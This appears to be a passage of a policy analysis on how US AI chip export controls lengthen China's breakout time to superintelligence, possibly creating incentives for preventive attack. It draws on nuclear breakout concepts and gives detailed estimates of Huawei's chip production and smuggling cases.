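# US Chip Export Controls, China's Longer AI Breakout Time, and the Incentive to Act First

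## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI), and of the machines that make them, to keep Chinese AI developers short of computing capacity. If the restrictions work, and both countries made an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, China would need longer than the United States. Some analysts think this asymmetry is itself dangerous. It could tempt the United States to make that attempt while no other country can keep up. It could also push China to sabotage American AI projects, or to act against Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips, before the gap becomes permanent. Others think a wide gap is safer than a narrow one.

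Some writers discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of superintelligence. AGI is a lower bar, meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across a broad range of tasks. The two ideas are closely linked because many of these writers, including Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think superintelligence may follow soon after AGI.

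### Compute and how an AI chip is made

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly AI chips in data centers, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 25,000 chips, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. By 2030, a single leading model could take millions. Export controls focus on chips because inspectors can count them, while algorithms and data, which also matter, can be sent over the internet. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for the American AI company Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. CSIS describes a two-part strategy in which export controls restrict China's supply of compute while industrial policy at home and partnerships abroad expand America's.

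Several firms help make each chip. Nvidia, the American market leader, designs its chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures them. Huawei, its main Chinese rival, relies chiefly on Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker. The factory builds circuits on a silicon disc in layers, using a lithography machine to project each layer's pattern onto the disc with light. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells and which China cannot buy. SMIC instead uses older deep ultraviolet machines and exposes the critical layers several times, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Finally, a packaging plant mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supply data fast enough to keep it busy. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's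 Micron make nearly all of that memory, and China cannot yet produce it at scale, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition between the two countries. A shortage at any of these stages limits how many chips can be finished.

### Breakout time, from Iran to AI

The argument takes its terms from nuclear policy. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) gives the usual sense of breakout, which is the time a country would need to produce enough fissile material for one bomb, often taken as 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Breakout time became the standard measure for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. It was two to three months before the interim accord of 2013, and the 2015 deal lengthened it to about twelve by capping centrifuges and uranium stocks. The extra months were meant to give other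 governments time to react. They feared what Iran Watch's *Iranian Nuclear Breakout* calls a "fait accompli", a weapons capability achieved before diplomacy or force can stop it. A deliberate rush of this kind is called a dash, and the response window is the time others have to respond before it is too late.

Breakout time measures capacity, not intent. In 2007 American intelligence agencies judged that Iran had the skills to build a bomb but had not decided to build one. Being able to build something decisive quickly, without having decided to, is called latency. By mid-2020 Iran had cut its breakout time to between three and six months, yet the Arms Control Association saw no sign that Tehran had changed its mind about building a bomb. The estimate also covers only the time needed to enrich the uranium. Iran would still have had to shape it into a core and fit the device to a missile, which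 former US officials estimated would take about a year.

In AI, breakout time means the time a state would need to reach superintelligence after deciding to commit all its resources to it. The term is less precise here than in its original use because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence takes, so there is no counterpart to the 25 kilograms. There may also be an equivalent of the missing year, since a superintelligence could design a perfect missile defense, but the state would still need factories to build it.

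The Iranian case also involved only one breakout time that mattered, while the AI argument needs two. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States could reach superintelligence 12 months after deciding to, and that China could arrive up to 6 months later without disaster. If China's own breakout time is 15 months, Beijing has 3 months to notice the American effort and start its own (12 + 6 − 15). If export controls lengthen China's breakout time to 30 months, the result is minus 12, so Beijing would have to start a year before Washington. In this simple picture, the controls prevent China from responding with a race of its own but don't shorten its time for sabotage, which it could still attempt at any moment before the American project succeeds.

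How much warning China would get is a separate matter. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that China would probably have time to notice and respond if AI took months or years to reach superintelligence, but might not if a sudden algorithmic breakthrough produced it.

Catch-up time is the time a follower needs to reach the leader's current level if the leader stops. It can be short even when breakout time is long. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan estimated that China's best models were several months or more behind America's. Anthropic attributes part of that closeness to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Distillation helps far less when a state is racing to build something nobody has built, because it has nothing to copy.

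### Preventive and preemptive attack

A preemptive attack is an attempt to strike first when an enemy has already decided to attack and is about to do so. A preventive attack, whether war or sabotage, is launched without an imminent threat because the attacker expects to be weaker later. In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War* (1987), the political scientist Jack Levy traced the preventive motive to leaders who see their military power declining against a rising adversary and fear the consequences. He expected the motive to grow with the speed of the decline and the size of the future inferiority, and to depend also on how likely a later war seems and on the odds of victory. A chip gap most directly affects the speed of the decline and the size of the inferiority.

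A Chinese strike on an American data center would normally count as preventive, because training an AI model is not an attack. The distinction becomes less clear late in a dash. If Chinese leaders believed that the United States was weeks from superintelligence and meant to use it immediately, they would probably describe the same strike as preemptive.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, the best-known proposal for living with these pressures. It describes a regime they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt once ran Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The strategy's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

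The deterrence argument starts from the claim that a rival's superintelligence project threatens other states because the rival could either lose control of its AI, endangering everyone, or keep control and dictate terms. Other states would therefore intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of escalating responses, from espionage through covert sabotage (such as corrupting a training run so that the model performs poorly) to open cyberattacks on power and cooling, missile strikes on data centers, and wider hostilities. They consider defense impractical, since burying a data center would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders could still betray it. A government that foresees these attacks does not try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists by default, much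 as mutual assured destruction restrained nuclear powers, and they propose stabilizing it with agreed escalation ladders, remote data centers and inspections. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a congressional commission had recommended in 2024, because China would not wait for it to finish.

The paper covers export controls in its part on nonproliferation, where the stated targets are "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. It calls for governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, with licenses for every sale, inspectors, and chips that can report their own location. Yet its example of a violation is a facility in Singapore that buys chips legally and reroutes them to China, and it dismisses as incoherent a policy of selling chips to any buyer, including adversaries. A few pages later, it expresses hope that Washington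 can persuade Beijing to guard its own chips, as the United States once helped Russia secure loose nuclear material. The paper therefore justifies the controls by the threat from terrorists and pariah states, but tighter enforcement would also restrict China, even though the paper favors working with China on nonproliferation.

Taiwan matters to competitiveness because it is the single source of advanced chips. Hendrycks and colleagues report that many analysts put the chance of a Chinese invasion within a decade in double digits. They argue that an invasion would hurt the West's AI more than China's and could turn a decisive Western advantage in chips into a Chinese one, and they recommend building chip factories at home.

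The case for deterrence rests on the premise that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities", but a decisive Western advantage in chips is a way of producing that disadvantage. The two can be reconciled, because peace under MAIM depends on each side's ability to sabotage, and China could have far fewer chips and still have excellent hackers. But Beijing would then have to accept being permanently behind, so long as it could stop the leader from gaining a runaway lead. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, doubts it would agree to this, since his premise is that China will reject any deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently second. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, faces the same difficulty in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, where he proposes coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

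### The argument in five steps

Stated in full, the case that chip controls create an incentive to act first needs five claims to hold.

1. The controls keep China's chip supply far behind. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% of Nvidia's aggregate computing power in 2026. Smuggling and legal loopholes narrow the gap in what Chinese firms can actually use, and Chan blames limited capital as well as the controls for the shortage at Chinese labs.

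2. The chip gap becomes a gap in breakout time. This holds only if compute is what limits a dash. Scarcity might instead drive Chinese engineers to better algorithms. Anthropic answers that finding better algorithms itself takes compute, because researchers must run experiments, and that the link tightens as AI takes over more of the research.

3. Leaders believe that arriving first decides the balance of power. Belief is what counts here, even if it is mistaken. President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely. There are also reasons to doubt the prize. IAPS notes that even a superintelligence would struggle to disarm a nuclear power whose command systems have no connection to outside networks.

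4. The side that expects to lose ground cannot be reassured. Political scientists call this a commitment problem: a state that is gaining power cannot credibly promise not to use that power later. Washington could swear never to exploit a superintelligence against China, and no court could hold it to its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) takes up whether the United States could make such a promise believable.

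5. Acting now would change the outcome at a bearable cost. Both countries have nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either going to war over a rival's outwardly harmless research. They add that the United States did risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that leaders would be likelier to gamble if they could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself.

The argument predicts three acts, which depend on the five claims to different degrees. In an American dash, Washington acts early to use a lead it fears losing, whether or not Beijing could be reassured. Chinese sabotage or strikes on American AI projects depend on all five claims, especially the one about what China would lose by acting. A move on Taiwan also depends on how it would affect each side's access to chips. In Lawfare, an outlet on law and national security, Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue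 that fear of an insurmountable American lead could give China an incentive to speed up its efforts to control the island and cut the flow of chips to the United States. The controls also strengthen this incentive, since China loses less when TSMC stops production if Washington has already barred it from buying TSMC's most advanced chips.

The rival view is that a large lead is stabilizing. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers and supports tighter controls, wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It argues that a "neck-and-neck race" would press companies on both sides to release models before testing them properly and would make governments afraid to regulate. A leader that is months ahead can slow down, and Anthropic expects China to engage more productively on safety when the American advantage is large. This argument is mostly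 about carelessness, whereas the fear of preventive attack is about what the weaker side does when it sees no way to catch up. Both could be right, since a 24-month lead might allow Washington to be careful and still give Beijing a reason to act first.

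## What the United States restricts and what still reaches China

The United States restricts sales of finished AI chips to China. It also restricts what China needs to make its own: chipmaking machines, the software for designing and producing chips, and high-bandwidth memory. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers both sets of controls. When it revised them in October 2023, it issued a separate rule for each, according to National Law Review's *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules*.

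The second layer matters more for breakout time. Once China had committed everything to a dash, the United States would presumably cut off chip sales. China could keep using the chips already in its data centers, but nearly all new ones would have to come from its own factories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China starts with one million chips and needs three million. It would wait four years if its factories made 500,000 a year, but only one year if they made two million. Importing an extra 500,000 chips beforehand would shorten the four-year wait to three, a much smaller gain than better factories would bring. Factories also take years to build, whereas chips sold under a new export license can be in a data center within months.

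### How the limits have changed

BIS issued the first rule on October 7, 2022, according to its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The rule's main measure is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200, which reached customers in 2024, performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China versions of its chips that had slower connections but were otherwise nearly as powerful.

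In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test. A chip now needs a license if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS further restricts exports of artificial intelligence and advanced chips to China* (2025). Performance density is roughly TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Without the density threshold, a company could split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The same revision required exporters to notify the government about some chips just below the thresholds. *More products and countries added to export restrictions on advanced chips*, by Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, reports that it also extended the license requirement to any company headquartered in an arms-embargoed country, wherever the chips were going.

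The December 2024 rules tightened the second layer by restricting more chipmaking machines and software, along with high-bandwidth memory that moves more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimeter. All high-bandwidth memory then in production exceeded that limit. The rules still allowed some trade in older technology. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception for limited exports to less advanced factories, and eight new warning signs exporters must watch for.

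A Chinese company can also design a chip itself and order it from a foreign factory. In January 2025 BIS made this harder by telling factories to presume that an advanced chip was restricted unless they could show otherwise. The same month it published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide and, according to BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, for the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of certain advanced AI models. Export Compliance Daily, a trade newsletter, lists 18 partner countries with easier access, including Japan, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Buyers in most other countries could each have received 26,900,000 TPP a year without a license, or about 1,700 H200s. BIS never enforced these requirements. According to Baker Botts' *Post Recission Forecasting the Trajectory of the New U.S. AI Chip Policy*,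 the Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025 that it would withdraw the rule.

The government reversed course faster on sales to China itself. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of about 2,400, low enough to fall outside the 2023 limits. Its fast memory still made it well suited to running finished models. In April 2025 the government imposed a license requirement based on memory and connection speed, which stopped H20 sales. In July it said it would grant licenses. TrendForce reports that by the time of Nvidia's November 2025 results, the company had H20 licenses but still could not ship Blackwell, its current generation of chips, to China. Nvidia also proposed the B30A, a weaker Blackwell chip. The White House refused to allow it in late 2025, although Forkast, a trade outlet, still described it as under review in the summer of 2026.

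On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China if the government received 25%, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The H200 has nearly seven times the total processing performance (TPP) of the H20, which the administration had stopped Nvidia from selling to China about eight months earlier.

### The H200 rule

The rule that put this into effect on January 15, 2026 covers chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS used to presume that it would refuse such applications and now considers each on its merits. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau's text, attaches several conditions:

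- Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States.
- The sales may not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.
- The buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China and certain other countries.

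The cap is high. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could apply for licenses to export up to 500,000 to China, although BIS could refuse them.

The policy is also oddly stricter on Chinese companies abroad than in China. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a data center in China gets a case-by-case review, while its subsidiary in Malaysia faces a presumption of denial. Yet chips inside China would help most in a dash, because Washington could not have them switched off.

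Outsiders can't easily establish how many H200s have reached China because US law keeps individual license applications confidential. Each delivery also depends on China allowing the purchase. In December 2025, days after Trump's announcement, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said China was rejecting the chip (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). The US policy was still in place in mid-July 2026, when a Senate bill proposed to write it into law, and BIS's summary of a further rule in November 2026 lists no changes to it.

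### What Congress may add

That Senate bill is the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block exports of advanced AI chips to adversaries, according to Lawfare. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House version 42 to 2 on January 21, 2026. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, led the Senate version, introduced on April 30. According to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, the bill would require the Commerce Department to certify that a sale meets certain conditions and to give Congress 30 days' notice. Forkast reports that Congress could use those days to pass a joint resolution against a license. A president who wanted the sale could veto the resolution, so blocking the sale would normally take two-thirds of both chambers.

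In July Banks got the bill into the Senate's version of the annual defense act. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), from his office, says it would ban exports of the most advanced chips for 18 months. An article on the office's website, *Tech* (2026), reports that the ban would have lasted two years in an earlier version. The article also describes two companion bills. The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. According to the article, Democrats had voted against opening debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran.

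Provisions in the Senate's version of the defense act don't always become law. In October 2025 the Senate passed a measure giving American buyers priority over Chinese ones (Bloomberg Government, *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China*, 2025), but Congress left it out of that year's final act. Banks's office says the measure's core ideas survived in the H200 rule's conditions on American supply. Of the three current bills, the MATCH Act affects breakout time most directly because it concerns chipmaking machines. The OVERWATCH Act would make chip policy harder for a president to reverse, at least for 18 months.

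### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese developer can use a chip without importing it by renting one in a Malaysian data center and sending its code and data over the internet. Chinese companies could also try to buy chips through foreign subsidiaries. The withdrawal of the diffusion rule had left doubt about whether such purchases need a license, and on May 31, 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that they do. Quartz (2026) reports that the issue was whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end processors through operations in countries such as Malaysia. CM Trade Law's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) traces the license requirement to November 2023.

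A rule on chip rental, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on November 19, 2026. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an export rule. The rule requires a supplier to get a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. BIS will consider applications case by case. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The same chips can train language models, so this exemption depends on data centers knowing what their customers run.

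"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H200s, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The limit applies to a single data center or to several linked data centers that operate as a unit. A Chinese developer might therefore still rent smaller clusters from several unconnected operators. These clusters would be more useful for running models than for training a very large one, because the chips in a training run must constantly exchange data.

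The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license, so as of early December the rule has had little time to reduce rentals. The rule may also change, since BIS is taking comments until January 19. Morrison Foerster calls some of the government's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals contestable.

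Rented computing shortens catch-up time, because a Chinese developer can use American chips to train and test models now. It shortens breakout time much less, since Washington could order the data centers to cut off Chinese customers as soon as a dash became apparent. Washington could not cut off access to smuggled chips that had already reached China.

### Smuggling and the Megaspeed inquiry

Faisal (2026), in *Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China*, adds up four American cases filed between November 2025 and October 2026. Eleven people have been charged, and two have pleaded guilty. Prosecutors describe a pattern in which a front company buys the hardware legally, the paperwork names a buyer who never receives it, and a broker in Southeast Asia sends it on to China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $500,000, the $974 million total represents roughly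 16,000 to 26,000 chips, about as many as OpenAI used to train GPT-4. If the allegations are true, this is a rough lower bound on smuggling, because court records show only what investigators have found.

One case announced on October 1, 2026, alone involves more than $300 million. The Department of Justice alleges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) that the owner of a California technology company used false documents and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said the owner had allegedly sold to the Chinese government. In August, Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people over 130 servers containing Nvidia's advanced chips and described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the central figure, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). If each server held the usual eight chips, that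 would be 1,040 chips. No court had tested the charges in either case when they were announced.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data center operator and Nvidia partner, is under investigation. American officials suspect it of diverting chips to China. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, also reports a suspicion that it sold Chinese companies remote access. Megaspeed says it complies with all applicable laws, including American export controls.

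The Commerce and Justice departments said in November 2026 that the Megaspeed investigation had lasted two years. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats open probe into Nvidia influence on US Megaspeed investigation* (2026), investigators asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June. In August, according to a Commerce official, Nvidia contacted the investigators directly and asked to meet one of them, saying that Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, had allowed the contact. Nvidia says it consults officials to answer questions and ask for guidance, and BIS says it enforces the rules "strictly by the book".

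Both parties in Congress are now investigating. On November 12, the Republican chairmen of three House committees asked Nvidia's former chief executive, its general counsel and Kessler to appear, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Mast, and Crawford Send Second Request to Jensen Huang* (2026). A fourth chairman requested briefings by December 2, partly to examine Nvidia's compliance with export law, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Requests Briefings from Nvidia and Department of Commerce Over Megaspeed*. On November 19, House Democrats wrote to the Commerce Secretary to ask whether his department had let Nvidia interfere with enforcement.

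### Why the future gap is hard to predict

A government's motive to attack preventively depends on how far behind it expects to fall. A Chinese planner who made a forecast in April 2025, when the H20 had just been blocked, would have had to revise it in July and again in December, when Trump approved the H200. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty, since neither government knows how many chips get through. Beijing would find it hard to justify an attack on American data centers if the next rule change might narrow the gap anyway. The same uncertainty could encourage Washington to act, because officials who expect a successor to relax the controls, or smugglers to defeat them, have more reason to use their lead while they have it.

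Most of the reversals, however, concern finished chips. Restrictions on chipmaking have mostly tightened since 2022, although the United States lifted a ban on chip-design software within weeks of imposing it in mid-2025. The MATCH Act would tighten them further. Beijing can therefore predict the restrictions on its chip factories better than its access to Nvidia's chips. Those factories would supply most of the chips it added during a dash.

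## How far China's chip production lags, and what that does to breakout time

Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI computing power that Chinese chip designers produce, so estimates of China's domestic supply depend mostly on how many of its Ascend AI chips Huawei can finish. In the most detailed estimate, published in September 2026, the research group Epoch AI put Huawei's output for the year at 1.5 million chips, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so analysts compare output in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022. On that scale, Huawei will produce about 880,000 in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million, which puts Huawei's share below 4%. Even at the ends of Epoch's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, its share is only 6%.

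### How many chips Huawei makes

Epoch based its estimate of 1.5 million chips on how much memory Huawei could get, since high-bandwidth memory (HBM) runs out before anything else. It expects 750,000 chips to use a slower, cheaper type of memory that China already makes in volume. Another 430,000 are older 910C chips, built with HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the December 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025. Chinese-made HBM is enough for only 240,000 chips, and newly smuggled HBM for perhaps 80,000. The total agrees with the Wall Street Journal's report of Huawei's plans. The smuggling figure is the least certain. Epoch inferred it from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors and calls the result highly speculative.

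Earlier estimates were lower. In *China's AI Chip Deficit* (Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025), Chris McGuire collected several of them and built two scenarios of his own. The percentages below compare Huawei's computing power with Nvidia's.

| Estimate of Huawei's output | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department (all of China) | 200,000 | | |
| SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm | 200,000–300,000 | | |
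| McGuire, median case | 400,000 | 1 million (under 3%) | 2 million (1%) |
| McGuire, aggressive case | 800,000 (5%) | 2 million (4%) | 4 million (2%) |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million (under 4%) | |

The estimates for 2025 differ by a factor of four, and memory probably explains much of the gap. SemiAnalysis thought Huawei could produce up to 1.5 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) but would lack the HBM to finish most of them. Epoch estimates that Chinese firms had stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks, enough for roughly 1.6 million 910C chips at eight stacks each. McGuire chose 800,000 chips as a deliberately extreme assumption, double the highest public estimate, and nine months later Epoch gave the same number as its best guess. American analysts had therefore badly undercounted Huawei's chips. The undercount made little difference to the share of computing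 power, which stays in single digits in every row of the table.

David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate for 2026 from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, or 1% to 2% of American output. Epoch's figure is equivalent to about 350,000 B300s.

It is even harder to tell how many of these chips China could have made alone. According to McGuire, Huawei used a shell company to buy nearly 3 million Ascend dies that TSMC illicitly made in 2023 and 2024. Epoch's data show that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips and 600,000 of the older 910B by the end of March 2026. Each 910C contains two dies and each 910B contains one, so those chips needed about 2.4 million dies, fewer than TSMC had made. Huawei's sales are therefore weak evidence of how many dies could be made by SMIC,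 the Chinese manufacturer Huawei would depend on in a dash.

Demand for Huawei's AI chips exceeds supply. Huawei has put off selling them abroad because Chinese customers want more than it can make, according to Shilov's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (2026). It also raised the price of the 950DT, its best current chip, by 60%, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of them in a single data center, half of all the 950DTs that Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

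### How good the chips are

On paper, Huawei's 910C performs at about three-quarters of the speed of an H100, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who got only 60% in practice. The 910C's successor, the 950, is slower still, at about half the speed of an H100 in the 8-bit arithmetic common in AI work. Huawei cut each die from about 665 square millimeters to about 400, probably because too many of the large dies SMIC makes are defective. Nvidia's B300 performs 13.5 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second, nearly seven times the 950's 2 quadrillion.

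The 950 compares better with the B300 when price is included. Epoch assumes that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300's lead narrows to 3.4 times in computing power per dollar and disappears in memory speed per dollar. In a breakout attempt, though, chip production would limit Beijing long before money did.

The 750,000 chips with slower memory, called the 950PR, are also poorly suited to a dash. Huawei designed them for the stage when a model processes a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little memory traffic. It intends the 950DT for training and for generating the answer. Only about half of Huawei's 2026 chips, the 950DTs and the leftover 910Cs, have the fast memory needed to train a large model.

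Huawei has moved up the launch of its next generation of chips, the 960. Deccan Chronicle's *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026) gives the first quarter of 2027 for the 960DT and the third for the 960PR. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance will be double what Huawei had indicated. Nvidia's chips are improving too, and Epoch expects the gap between the two companies' best chips to reach about 17.5 times in 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, account for the faster schedule and still expect Huawei to be about four years behind in 2030.

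An earlier launch also doesn't ease the memory shortage. The 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026), a Russian trade report. Epoch assumes 96 gigabytes for the 950DTs that ship in 2026, so the same memory supply would be enough for only a third as many 960DTs.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips so closely that each can exchange data with any other at full speed, while Huawei plans to link 8,192. Epoch considers this the area where Huawei competes best, but distant chips in such a large group share connections that can become congested, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how congested they get. Huawei's software is also a handicap. DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with help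 from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

### Yield, memory and lithography

SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimeter, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch expects TSMC to keep that twofold advantage through 2030 because SMIC cannot buy the machines that print finer patterns.

Yield, the share of dies that work, is harder to determine, and Epoch illustrates it by assuming that 70% of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. Defects occur at random, so a larger die is more likely to have one. At the same defect rate, about 35% of 400 mm² dies would work, 18% of 665 mm² dies, and 12% of 800 mm² dies, about the size of Nvidia's. If SMIC's defect rate is close to this, the smaller dies in the 950 make sense, and copying Nvidia's design would waste most of the silicon.

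For now CXMT, China's largest memory maker, matters more than SMIC. Epoch expects Huawei to use up its foreign HBM in 2026, after which it will depend on smuggling and on what CXMT and a smaller firm, XMC, can make. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT used 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025 and will use 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Other Chinese chip designers also want that memory, so Epoch assumes Huawei's share will fall from 75% to 65%.

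Chinese engineers are trying to build their own advanced lithography machines, but Epoch doubts they will succeed before 2030. Until then, SMIC must rely on repeated exposures. Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026) describes a version with four exposures per layer and says it is unclear whether Huawei's unusual route will ever reach the cutting edge.

That route is to stack one layer of circuits on top of another, which Huawei calls LogicFolding. The company expects to match the performance of 1.4-nanometer chips by 2031, according to Caixin's *Huawei Targets 1.4-Nanometer Chip Performance by 2031 With New Design Architecture* (2026). TSMC aims to produce 1.4-nanometer chips by 2029. Huawei reports that partly folding its 2026 phone chip raised transistor density by 54% and cut power use by 41%, and export controls don't cover most of the tools for bonding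 two layers. But AI chips are larger and run far hotter than phone chips, and a stack fails if either layer does. At the defect rate Epoch assumes, only about 1% of two-layer stacks of 800-square-millimeter dies would work. Huawei does not plan a folded Ascend AI chip until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to stack denser dies.

### The two countries' total compute

China could start a dash with its existing stock of chips and add to it from annual production. That stock also includes Nvidia chips that Chinese firms bought before the controls tightened, under license, or from smugglers.

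CSIS projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of about three to one. Counting chips understates the gap because American chips are faster. If the average American chip were three times as powerful, the ratio in computing power would be nine to one. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), published by the research organization Forethought, gives that figure. In *America and China*, a November 2026 Hoover Institution piece in Freedom Frequency, Dan Wang puts the ratio at roughly seven to one.

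Both ratios are much smaller than the gap in new supply. Adamson, Khan and colleagues estimated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* that the United States would gain 31 times as much AI computing power as China in 2026 if no chips were exported or smuggled. Selling China the B30A would reduce that ratio to below four. China's position today depends heavily on foreign chips.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia for Epoch. They counted the rooftop cooling units in satellite images and worked out how much heat the equipment could remove. This gave a power capacity of 286 megawatts for the four buildings that appear to house AI chips. Vapor plumes and blurred fan blades suggested that three of the four buildings were running. Cottier and Bye then used the dates of Huawei's chip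 sales to estimate which chips were inside.

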